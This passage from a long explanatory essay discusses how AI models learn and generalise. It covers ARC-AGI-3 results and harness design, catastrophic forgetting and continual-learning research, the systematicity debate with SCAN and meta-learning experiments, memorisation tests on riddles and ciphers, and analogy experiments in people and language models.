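The best of the four leading models in the April paper, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. A model would get about that score by finishing the easy first level of four five-level games at human speed and nothing else. Two successors to these models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize found recurring errors in 160 of their games. In July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, and within months several models scored close to the maximum.

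| 2026 | Model | Games | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% and its 38.3% with preserved reasoning are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of games. On the public games, the new settings raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%, which is still below OpenAI's estimate for people. The Next Web points out a similar mistake in reports, including its own, that compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a rise of 54.9 percentage points in two months.

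Other companies' models followed, and ARC Prize's November leaderboard lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the competition results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

The winning programs in that competition run offline, without calling a company's large model. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, solved 91.25% of the private version 2 puzzles, against 24% for the previous year's winner, and three other teams passed 85%. On version 3 the best entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. The most interesting result for Chollet's argument may be that a model with only 76 million adjustable values, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on version 2's public leaderboard. A system can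 therefore learn some of these puzzles without first training on internet text, though this one still failed most of them.

GPT-6 Astra's shorthand for the games suggests how it learned so quickly. In a game about carrying things, one note that ARC Prize published recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. In another game, Astra's plan was an ordered list of coloured mechanisms to lengthen or shorten. When ARC Prize also let it run code in a maze game with guards, it wrote separate small programs to find routes, handle combat, predict patrols, and check its predictions against what happened.

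On average, Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded, but leading models tended to play about as efficiently as people once they had worked out a game's rules. The 99.9% run was far more expensive than human testers, though, at $18,817, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid the testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

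### Whether the memory belongs to the machine

The two harnesses differ in how much past information they give the model. The standard version that OpenAI examined in July gave the model its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the reasoning that had led to them. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. A single picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so about 42 pictures alone would fill that space.

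Astra's score depended far more on whether the harness preserved its reasoning than on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize requested. In the standard harness, it scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the effort setting. In the harness that preserved its reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none".

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a sensible rule from Chollet for what to allow. He rejects harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for the test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper shows why the distinction matters. With a harness that Duke University researchers had built around three of the public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, with much of the skill coming from the researchers, but stayed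 at 0% on another.

By Chollet's rule, the harness that preserves reasoning is part of the system. It contains nothing about the games, and the same settings work when a customer asks the model to fix software. The standard harness measures something narrower, which is how well a model can write notes that let it continue after losing everything else. This is a real skill, and ARC Prize expects a future AGI to have enough of it to win this way, but nobody tests people like that. Running code during a game, however, gives a model help that the human testers lacked, since they had neither a computer to program nor a scratch pad.

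### Why a full score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says Astra's result is not proof of AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have a definite end, whereas real work is often open-ended. Similarly, a person who quickly masters 55 unfamiliar video games has shown an impressive ability to learn, but an employer would still not know whether they could learn to run a building site.

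ARC Prize has been less cautious about low scores. When it published its human data in April, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Failing a test can rule out AGI if passing is necessary for AGI, even if passing isn't sufficient. But the failure has to come from the system being tested, and by July it was clear that some of the low scores came partly from a harness that discarded the model's reasoning. The early scores were therefore weaker evidence against AGI than they looked, even if the conclusion was right.

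The foundation also describes its target as the remaining gap between AI and people, so it retires each version once machines catch up. ARC-AGI-4, which it plans for early 2027, will test whether a system can invent new ideas, according to Faisal. This approach is useful for finding weaknesses but less suited to confirming that none are left, because the designers will always look for another task that machines fail.

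### Learning that disappears with the conversation

In his formula, Chollet assumes for simplicity that a system begins each task with only what was built in, but he says the formula could be extended to lifelong learning. Scores on the ARC tests also don't depend on whether a system remembers a game the next day. A person who has played one of these games will probably recognise it a month later and play it better.

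Language models can learn in two ways. With in-context learning, the model reads new material in its context, such as the moves of a game or three examples of an invented verb, and uses it immediately, but its weights (the adjustable values set in training) stay the same. Further training changes the weights and so affects every later conversation. Astra mastered the ARC games through in-context learning. Companies normally serve a model with fixed weights, so when a conversation ends, the model keeps nothing from it unless the harness has saved notes.

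Saved notes can make up for much of what an AI model doesn't remember, just as good records let a doctor treat a patient she has forgotten. But notes preserve facts better than skills, which is why it is hard to learn the violin from a book. The model also has to find and reread the right note each time, which uses some of its limited context. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage in their 2025 assessment of AI against human abilities.

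The two ways of learning need very different amounts of data. Astra could learn a game within a few dozen moves, but developers train a model's weights on far more text than any person encounters. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who organise the BabyLM contest for training models on child-sized amounts of language, estimate that children hear or read 2 to 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times the child's total.

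The ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability. A child also sees, touches and asks questions, and has a brain that evolved for the task. The model, meanwhile, learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which no 13-year-old does. The BabyLM contest gives a fairer comparison. On its language tests in the first year, the best small models, trained on at most 100 million words, beat some models trained on trillions. But they trained on the same text many times and did not acquire a 13-year-old's knowledge of the world. Models seem to need much less text to learn grammar than the ratio suggests, but they still need a great deal to acquire broad knowledge.

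### Why new training erases old skills

A developer could try to make learning last by training the model a little more after every conversation. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills when it trains on new ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after they taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. Its ability to add one collapsed after a little practice adding two. People also forget, but learning to add two does not usually make them forget how to add one.

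A model with only two weights can show why learning a new task may erase an old one. Its output is *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, and both weights start at 1. The old task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, which the model already does. The new task is to output 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on the new task raises *w*<sub>1</sub> to 3 but leaves *w*<sub>2</sub> unchanged, because *w*<sub>2</sub> has no effect on the output when the second input is 0. The model now gets the new task right but outputs 4 on the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, so the model has enough capacity. It forgets because training on the new task doesn't penalize errors on the old one.

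The simplest remedy is rehearsal, which means mixing old examples with the new ones. It solves the two-weight problem completely, but it is expensive when the old examples are trillions of words, and the developer has to guess which skills need rehearsing. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a cheaper method in 2017, elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

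*total error = error on new task + λ Σ*<sub>*i*</sub> *F*<sub>*i*</sub> *(w*<sub>*i*</sub> *− w*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*old*</sup>*)*<sup>*2*</sup>

Here *F*<sub>*i*</sub> estimates how much the old task depends on weight *i*, and *λ* sets how strongly to protect the old skills. The method works best when the old skills leave many weights almost unused. In the two-weight model both weights matter, so the penalty stops *w*<sub>1</sub> somewhere between 1 and 3, and the model gets both tasks partly wrong. Because the method protects each weight separately, it cannot account for the way lowering *w*<sub>2</sub> would make up for raising *w*<sub>1</sub>.

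### Recent work on continual learning

Research on continual learning aims to build systems that keep learning without losing what they know. Several recent methods try to limit forgetting by changing as little of the model as possible. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a model a large bank of memory slots and, for each new fact, trained only the slots the model used much more for that fact than for ordinary text. The model learned the new facts as well as it did with ordinary training, but its score on general-knowledge questions it could previously answer fell by 11 per cent instead of 89 per cent. An 11 per cent loss is still serious for a system that has to learn every day.

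How much a model forgets when it learns a new task also depends on how it is trained. In 2025, Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared imitation of worked examples with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training favours the better ones. For the same gain on a new task, the models trained by reinforcement forgot less. The amount of forgetting depended largely on how far training had changed the model's behaviour on the new task. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the model's existing behaviour, whereas imitation can move the model further away to match the examples.

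Other researchers have tried to turn in-context learning into lasting changes in the model. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own study material from a passage, then updated its weights using that material. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, without the passage in the prompt, rose to 47 per cent, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. But as the model was trained on more passages in sequence, its performance on the earlier ones declined.

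In early 2026 Shenfeld and colleagues used a model as its own teacher. One copy is given a demonstration of a new skill in its context, and a second copy, without the demonstration, is trained to respond as the first would. Their model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. The method depends on the first copy being able to learn the skill from its context, so it suits models that already learn quickly within a conversation. Keeping a handful of skills through a planned sequence of training is also much easier than what people do, which is to learn for decades from whatever happens to them.

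## Generalising beyond the training data

A skill is of little use if it works only on the cases that came up during training. Almost every case is new in some respect, but some kinds of novelty are much harder to handle than others. For a spam filter trained on thousands of lottery scams, another lottery scam is a new case of a familiar kind. Someone who has just learned the made-up verb "to dax" and then hears "dax twice" has to understand a new combination of familiar parts. A player who starts an ARC-AGI-3 game without knowing its rules or aim faces a new kind of case.

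Neural networks have for decades handled new cases well when they are similar to the training data. Most of the debate about generalisation has been about new combinations of familiar elements, because people seem to handle these without effort.

### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the ease with which people recombine ideas shows what thoughts are made of. Their target was connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. Today's language models are networks of this general type. The argument runs as follows:

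1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts have parts. Both thoughts contain the same representations of John, the girl and loving in different arrangements, so a mind that can form one can form the other.
3. A neural network either lacks such parts or has them. If it lacks them, nothing in its design explains why the two abilities go together. If it has them, it is merely one way of running a system of symbols, much as a chip is one way of running a program.
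4. So connectionism is not a theory of how people think. At best, it describes the hardware on which a symbol-using mind runs.

To support the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare a native speaker with someone who has memorised a phrase book. The phrase-book learner might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers do not have gaps like this.

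The third premise is easiest to see in a tiny network. Suppose one unit stands for "John as lover" and another for "the girl as loved". Switching on both represents the thought that John loves the girl. The thought that the girl loves John needs two more units, "the girl as lover" and "John as loved", and nothing guarantees that the network has them.

Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, replied that a network can have such a guarantee if its designer builds it in. He represented each thing and each role as a list of numbers, and combined them by multiplication:

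*John loves the girl = John ⊗ lover + girl ⊗ loved*

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other to form a grid. If John is (1, 0), the girl is (0, 1), the lover role is (1, 0) and the loved role is (0, 1), the thought that John loves the girl is a two-by-two grid with 1s at the top left and bottom right. The reverse thought has 1s in the other two corners. A network that represents thoughts this way has all four cells, so it can represent both. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, point out that Smolensky still accepted part of the argument, agreeing that systematicity follows almost automatically from symbols but takes considerable ingenuity to achieve in a network.

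Kenneth Aizawa argued that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes his example, a computer whose alphabet contains whole words such as "John", "Mary" and "loves". Its program could write "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that such a program needs an extra rule to block the second sentence, whereas the simplest program allows both. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the argument about what a design does by default, and a neural network's default behaviour depends on its training as well as its architecture.

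Another reply is that people are less systematic than the argument assumes. David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical but hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed this difficulty on limited memory, and noted that people easily follow other long chains of clauses, such as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. The exchange was about productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences, which the argument from systematicity does not need to assume. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn also allowed exceptions, including idioms.

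The premise that human thought is systematic seems true of thoughts about who loves whom, but it is doubtful for all thinking, because people need years of schooling to become systematic in mathematics and logic.

Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of why minds are systematic. They did not deny that a network could behave systematically, but one that merely stored every sentence of a tiny language would not provide that explanation. When we judge a machine, its behaviour matters more than whether it merely implements a symbolic system. But the explanation is still useful, because nobody can test every combination.

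### Commands with a missing verb

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned the dispute into an experiment called SCAN. The task is to translate each of 20,910 commands, built from 13 words, into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which process a command one word at a time, and varied which commands they held back for the test.

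| Commands used in training | Commands in the test | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, and everything without it | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, and everything without it | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

The networks could hardly ever carry out "jump twice", although they had learned "walk twice" and "run twice". They did much better with "turn left" because the action of turning left also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so training showed them how it fits into longer sequences. Adding 32 different combinations containing "jump" to the training raised the score on other combinations to 88.4%. The networks could therefore generalise, but only after seeing many examples that a person would probably not need.

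The result for long commands is harder to interpret. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) reports that about 80% of the long test commands contain a pattern such as "walk around left thrice". This pattern alone takes 24 actions, which made it too long to appear in training. The test therefore measured the effects of both length and a missing combination.

Later models overcame both problems. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes giving a language model eight examples of how to split a long command into short ones, and 14 examples of how to translate short ones. This method scored 99.7% on the long commands, according to *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation* (2022). But people had worked out how to split the commands and had chosen the 14 examples to cover everything SCAN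 commands can mean. The model had to apply the rules reliably, which the older networks could not do, but it did not have to discover them.

### Practice in 100,000 small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to directly train the ability to recombine. They used a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with about 1.4 million adjustable values. They trained it on 100,000 short exercises, each with its own invented language. In each exercise, the network was given some translated phrases and had to translate others. In one language, "dax" means a red circle and "wif" a green one, "dax fep" means three red circles, and "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green.

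The researchers then tested the network and 25 people on a language kept out of the network's training. People's answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time, and the network's 82.4%. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. On SCAN's "jump" test, a network trained in a similar way made errors on 0.22% of commands, but it failed all of the long commands.

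The network matched people closely partly because the researchers deliberately included typical human mistakes in its training answers, at about the rate at which people had made them. Its best version got everything right when it always gave its most probable answer, which shows that the network had also learned the rules of the test language.

Goodale and Mascarenhas retested a version of the network that had been trained without the human mistakes and that Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic. They kept the example phrases but replaced the test phrases with 100 random ones. The network got 51 of them right under every assignment of words to colours, but got 25 wrong every time. It could learn a word that means "repeat twice" or "repeat eight times", though less reliably as the number rose. It could not learn "repeat nine times", or even "repeat once". All the rules in its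 training had produced between two and eight circles.

Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give their new phrases to people, so they could not measure how well people would handle them. Still, it is hard to imagine someone who understands "repeat eight times" but not "repeat nine times". Lake and Baroni had themselves written that the method works when a new exercise resembles the training exercises and fails when it is of a new kind. The network had learned to recombine words within a narrow range of languages.

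Special training of this sort can still beat general training on the tasks it targets. GPT-4 scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, and *Compositional-ARC* (2025) reports that a small network trained by their method outperformed leading general-purpose language models on tasks that combine geometric changes to a grid.

A recent successor to the "dax" test uses the made-up verb "blorked". In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) used only active sentences to teach people and models which nouns could blork which others. They then tested them on passive sentences, such as "The … has always been blorked by the …". In one experiment, white things blorked red things, a pattern that fits no English verb. People did about as well with passive sentences as with active ones, but the models did much worse with passive ones. The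 models succeeded only when the verb's subjects were people and its objects were drinks, so that it could mean something like "sip".

The result suggests that these models relied on the meanings of familiar verbs where people could rely on grammar alone. But the largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Wilson and Frank also taught the models by changing their weights, whereas large models can often learn a new word from their context.

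### When memory passes for generalisation

The 2023 network's limits were easy to find because its makers published exactly what it trained on. A commercial language model trains on a far wider range of data, and outsiders rarely know what that data includes, so they have to look for indirect signs that a right answer came from memory.

One sign that a model has not fully generalised beyond its training data is that it does better when the task or the answer is common. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted this from the way developers train language models. A system trained to guess the next word learns which words are likely, and this should affect its answers even when likelihood is irrelevant to the task. A shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, is a good test because the rule is equally simple for every shift, but some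 shifts are more common than others. A shift of 13, which is common on the internet, turns "cat" into "png", and a shift of 12, which is rare, turns it into "omf".

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of these tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did far better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks. For example, it scored 99.9% when forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 100% for the first letter. But its accuracy in decoding shift ciphers still ranged from 92% when the hidden message was likely text to 47% when it was unlikely. On a sorting task made harder by using only words that begin with *i*, o1 was also better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

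Despite these effects, o1 must have been applying the rule much of the time, because it decoded nearly half of the unlikely messages, which nobody could guess. It seems to combine the rule with expectations about likely text, as people do when they read smudged handwriting, but those expectations sometimes override the rule.

With nonsense words, a model can't rely on guessing likely text. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, decoded nonsense words written in a shift cipher but failed to encode the same text. This was a single trial, so it is weak evidence of how often the model fails.

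Testers can also alter a familiar problem. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a system that relies on memory will tend to repeat its old answer when a small edit changes the right one, and may fail a problem it previously solved when an edit changes only the wording. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes several such tests in mathematics, including GSM-Symbolic, which turns word problems into templates and fills in different numbers. However, *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that changing the numbers also changes the mathematics. A lower score may therefore mean that the new problem is harder.

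*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested models and people on 30 well-known riddles and on altered versions with the trick removed. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the originals but only 50.7% on the altered versions. The 100 human participants showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions.

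The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue. The better the models remembered a riddle, the more likely they were to solve it and to get its altered version wrong. This is good evidence that memory produced some of the right answers and some of the wrong ones.

The riddle study is weaker evidence of a difference between models and people. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, so they compared models that remembered many of the riddles with people who mostly did not. Someone who had heard the cowboy riddle many times might also answer "the horse" without listening to the end. The models also had their extended reasoning switched off and could give only a one-sentence explanation. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the other models, and its score fell least on the altered versions.

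### Training on near-copies of a test

A developer can raise a model's score on a hidden test without seeing the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one way to do this. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles like the public examples and solve them, checks the solutions, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the process. After millions of such puzzles, nearly every puzzle in the hidden test will closely resemble one from training, so the model can score well on puzzles it has never seen with little or no need to adapt to anything new.

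ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of its test, whether or not the developers intended it. Its evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test presents each puzzle as a grid of digits, which people see on a screen as colours. ARC Prize's prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or the colour code, but the model correctly matched 3 with green ("Target is Green (3)") and 6 with magenta.

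The model could not have worked out from the digits that 3 means green, so its training almost certainly included ARC material. But the colour code is public, and ARC Prize publishes example puzzles for developers to use, so the model could have learned the code without seeing the hidden puzzles. Its knowledge of the code also doesn't show how much of its score came from practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize sensibly concludes that hidden test puzzles should differ in kind from the public examples.

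### What could still be new

The ARC-AGI-3 games were an attempt to follow that advice, and the near-perfect scores of late 2026 are the best evidence so far that current models can handle new kinds of case. They are stronger evidence than the riddles or "blorked", which tested older or smaller models, or models with their reasoning switched off. They are not conclusive, because 25 of the games are public and a developer could generate many more like them to train on.

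Unsolved research problems offer a different kind of test, because a model cannot have remembered a solution that no one has written down. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) raises doubts about AI reasoning but also reports one such success, in May 2026, when a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics. The model may have remembered every method it used, but human mathematicians also rely on methods they have learned.

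Whether a case is new depends on how one describes it. Almost any long sentence is new as a string of words. Even a puzzle invented this morning is familiar as an exercise in working out a rule from a few examples, both to a language model and to an adult who has played a lot of games. A test that had to be new in every respect would be unfair to people as well as to models.

It is more useful to ask how different a task can be from a system's training before the system starts to fail. Researchers could answer this precisely for the 2023 network because they knew that its training stopped at eight circles and could ask it for nine. For leading language models, nobody outside the companies that build them can do the same without access to the training data.

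## Carrying knowledge from one domain to another

One way to handle an unfamiliar task is to borrow from a subject you already know. In the 1840s the French physician Jean Poiseuille, who wanted to understand how blood moves through small vessels, published experiments on water in thin glass tubes. He found that for smooth flow at a fixed pressure, the flow rate is proportional to the fourth power of the tube's radius, so halving the radius cuts the flow to one sixteenth. Doctors still use this rule to explain why a slight narrowing of a vessel can greatly reduce blood flow. They also have to know where the comparison fails, because a living artery, unlike a glass tube, can widen.

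A system could know plumbing and cardiology equally well but be unable to use one to think about the other. It could explain what limescale does to a pipe and what fatty deposits do to an artery, and it could pass an exam in either subject. But when given a heart patient with an unfamiliar problem, it would never apply what it knows about finding faults in plumbing. An average score across many subjects cannot reveal this gap, because a collection of separate specialists could get the same average as a system that connects what it knows.

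Testers can look for the gap by asking questions that need both subjects, or by measuring whether learning one subject helps with the other:

*transfer from A to B = score on B after learning A − score on B without learning A*

If trainee cardiologists score 60% after a plumbing course and similar trainees score 55% without one, the transfer is 5 percentage points. Transfer can also be negative, as when a British driver in France looks the wrong way at a junction out of habit.

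### Fodor on relevance

Jerry Fodor made the ability to connect subjects central to his account of the mind in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that perception relies on modules, special-purpose systems with little access to the rest of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has just measured them.

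Fodor thought that in the central part of the mind, which decides what to believe and what to do, any belief can in principle count as evidence for or against any other, so even botany might bear on astronomy. In 2012, for example, Japanese researchers found a sudden jump in radioactive carbon in tree rings from 774 and 775, which most specialists now attribute to a burst of particles from the sun. Fodor added that support for a belief also depends on the whole set of beliefs around it. We might prefer one theory because it makes our overall picture simpler, which we can't find out by checking beliefs one at a time.

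This freedom makes relevance hard to compute. Someone with 100,000 beliefs has about 5 billion pairs of beliefs that might bear on each other, and about 167 trillion groups of three. A mind cannot examine them all before deciding whether to cross the road. It has to ignore nearly all of them, but it seems to need to know which are relevant before it can choose which to ignore.

Philosophers call this the frame problem, after a narrower problem that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that reasons in logic needs an explicit statement that painting a block does not move it, and another for every other fact that painting leaves unchanged. Researchers have largely solved the narrower problem by letting programs assume that nothing changes without a reason. Fodor replied that this rule works only if someone has already chosen sensible facts to track. He invented the "fridgeon",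 any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Switching it on turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, yet no sensible mind would update its beliefs about all of them.

Fodor's argument better describes what thought can do than what it usually does. His main evidence came from science, where thousands of people spend decades looking for connections. One person making a quick decision may rely on rough shortcuts and miss most of the relevant facts.

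Language models have made one part of the problem easier, which is comparing large amounts of information. When a standard transformer reads a text of 100,000 tokens, it compares each token with all the earlier ones, about 5 billion pairs in total, and it does this many times. But these comparisons cover only what is in the model's context, and the model still has to learn which similarities matter. For example, a story about a general can contain the answer to a question about a tumour even though the two have few words in common.

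### How often people make the connection

Schools once taught Latin partly because people believed it trained the mind for everything else. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth examined this kind of idea by giving people a lot of practice at one narrow task and then testing them on similar ones. In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of small rectangles. According to Thorndike's later summary, they improved only 44% as much on other shapes of the same size, and 30% as much on larger rectangles. Practice at judging lines of about an inch did not improve people's judgment of lines of six to twelve inches.

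Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over only to the extent that two tasks share elements. The experiments were small, and one result looks odd. People improved 52% as much on areas that differed in both shape and size as on the areas they had practiced with, which is more than when only one of these changed. Still, later psychologists have repeatedly confirmed the general finding that training helps most with tasks close to the trained one.

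Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied transfer between more distant domains in 1980, using a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue it passes through. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some participants first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads, so the general sends small groups along many roads at once.

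About 10% of people found the converging-rays solution unaided. About 30% found it after reading the story, and about 75% did once the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Most people could use the analogy, but many didn't think of it until prompted, even though they had read the story minutes earlier. In a 1983 follow-up, Gick and Holyoak asked people to compare two stories with the same solution, which roughly doubled the share who then solved the problem without a hint.

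Knowledge of a subject also affects which similarities people notice. Michelene Chi and colleagues found in 1981 that physics students sorted problems by visible features, such as pulleys or ramps, while experts sorted them by the principle needed to solve them. When Kevin Dunbar observed molecular biology laboratories in the 1990s, he found that scientists used analogies in their daily work but drew most of them from closely related biology.

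Most people miss a distant analogy that nobody has pointed out, so it would be unfair to say that a machine lacks human-level transfer because it misses one too. It is reasonable, though, to expect a machine to use an analogy after a hint. A stricter standard makes sense for a machine that is supposed to do original science, because it should be compared with the few people who made the connection. Missing the connection is also harder to excuse in such a machine, since it has read about far more subjects than any of them.

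### Analogy tests for language models

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the radiation problem to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Given the problem alone, the model suggested injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. After reading the story of the general, it proposed the converging rays and correctly matched the general with the doctor and the army with the rays. When it was also given two irrelevant stories, it suggested the injection again, but found the right answer when told to consider the stories.

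This is very similar to what people do, although it was an informal test on a well-known problem. The same model did worse on a task from a study of children. The children heard a story about a genie with a similar problem, then had to move gumballs into a bowl that was out of reach. GPT-3 could match parts of the story to parts of the task, but its plans for moving the gumballs made no mechanical sense.

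Webb and colleagues mostly compared GPT-3 with university students on shorter puzzles. In a letter-string puzzle, the solver sees "a b c d" become "a b c e" and has to change "i j k l" in the same way. In a digit matrix, the solver fills the gap in a three-by-three grid of numbers that follows hidden rules. GPT-3 beat the average student on both. But the students did clearly better than GPT-3 at choosing which of two stories had the same causal pattern as a third, especially when the stories were about different subjects.

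In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested whether the models would still succeed when the puzzles looked less like their training data. They invented alphabets with some letters moved. If "b" and "u" swap places, for instance, the letter after "t" is "b", so "q r s t" should become "q r s b". In other versions, they replaced the letters with symbols or moved the gap in the matrix away from the bottom right corner.

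| Puzzle | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple letter strings, all alphabets | 75.4% | 45.2% |
| Letter strings with three added complications | 26.0% | 19.5% |
| Digit matrix, gap at bottom right | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Digit matrix, gap anywhere | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Matrix with symbols for digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |

The moved gap is the most telling case because it should make almost no difference to someone who understands the rules of the grid. It made no difference to people, but GPT-4's score fell by a third or more. In the story task, GPT-4 was right on 16 of 18 problems when the correct story came first and on only 11 when it came second. But replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected the models, so they had not just memorised sequences of numbers. The human advantage was also much smaller on complicated letter strings, where people got about three quarters of the answers wrong.

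The original researchers had already replied to an earlier version of this challenge in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that strange alphabets test counting as well as analogy, and that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles when it could run code to track letter positions. Lewis and Mitchell have a partial answer, since the models they tested could usually name the next letter in a strange alphabet when asked directly. But naming one letter is easier than tracking several while working out a rule.

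All these models answered without reasoning step by step, and they are several generations old. Newer models have largely overcome this sort of difficulty. The best systems of 2026 solve most of the ARC puzzles, which have the same form as the letter strings. The result with the moved gap therefore shows a weakness in GPT-4 and shouldn't count against its successors.

Even with better scores, these tests only show that a solver can match the two halves of an analogy, because the puzzle supplies both. Gick and Holyoak's participants found this matching fairly easy but had difficulty remembering the analogous case. Webb and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-3 could not search its past for a useful case, and that it went back to its old answer once the general's story was no longer in its context.

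### Training on one subject and testing on another

Another kind of experiment trains a model on one subject and measures how its scores on others change, as Thorndike and Woodworth did with people. Researchers often choose mathematics because its answers are easy to check. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) justifies the hope that such training will carry over by citing research in which learning mathematics improved people's general reasoning. This is a weak reason to expect it in machines, since most training carries over so little in people.

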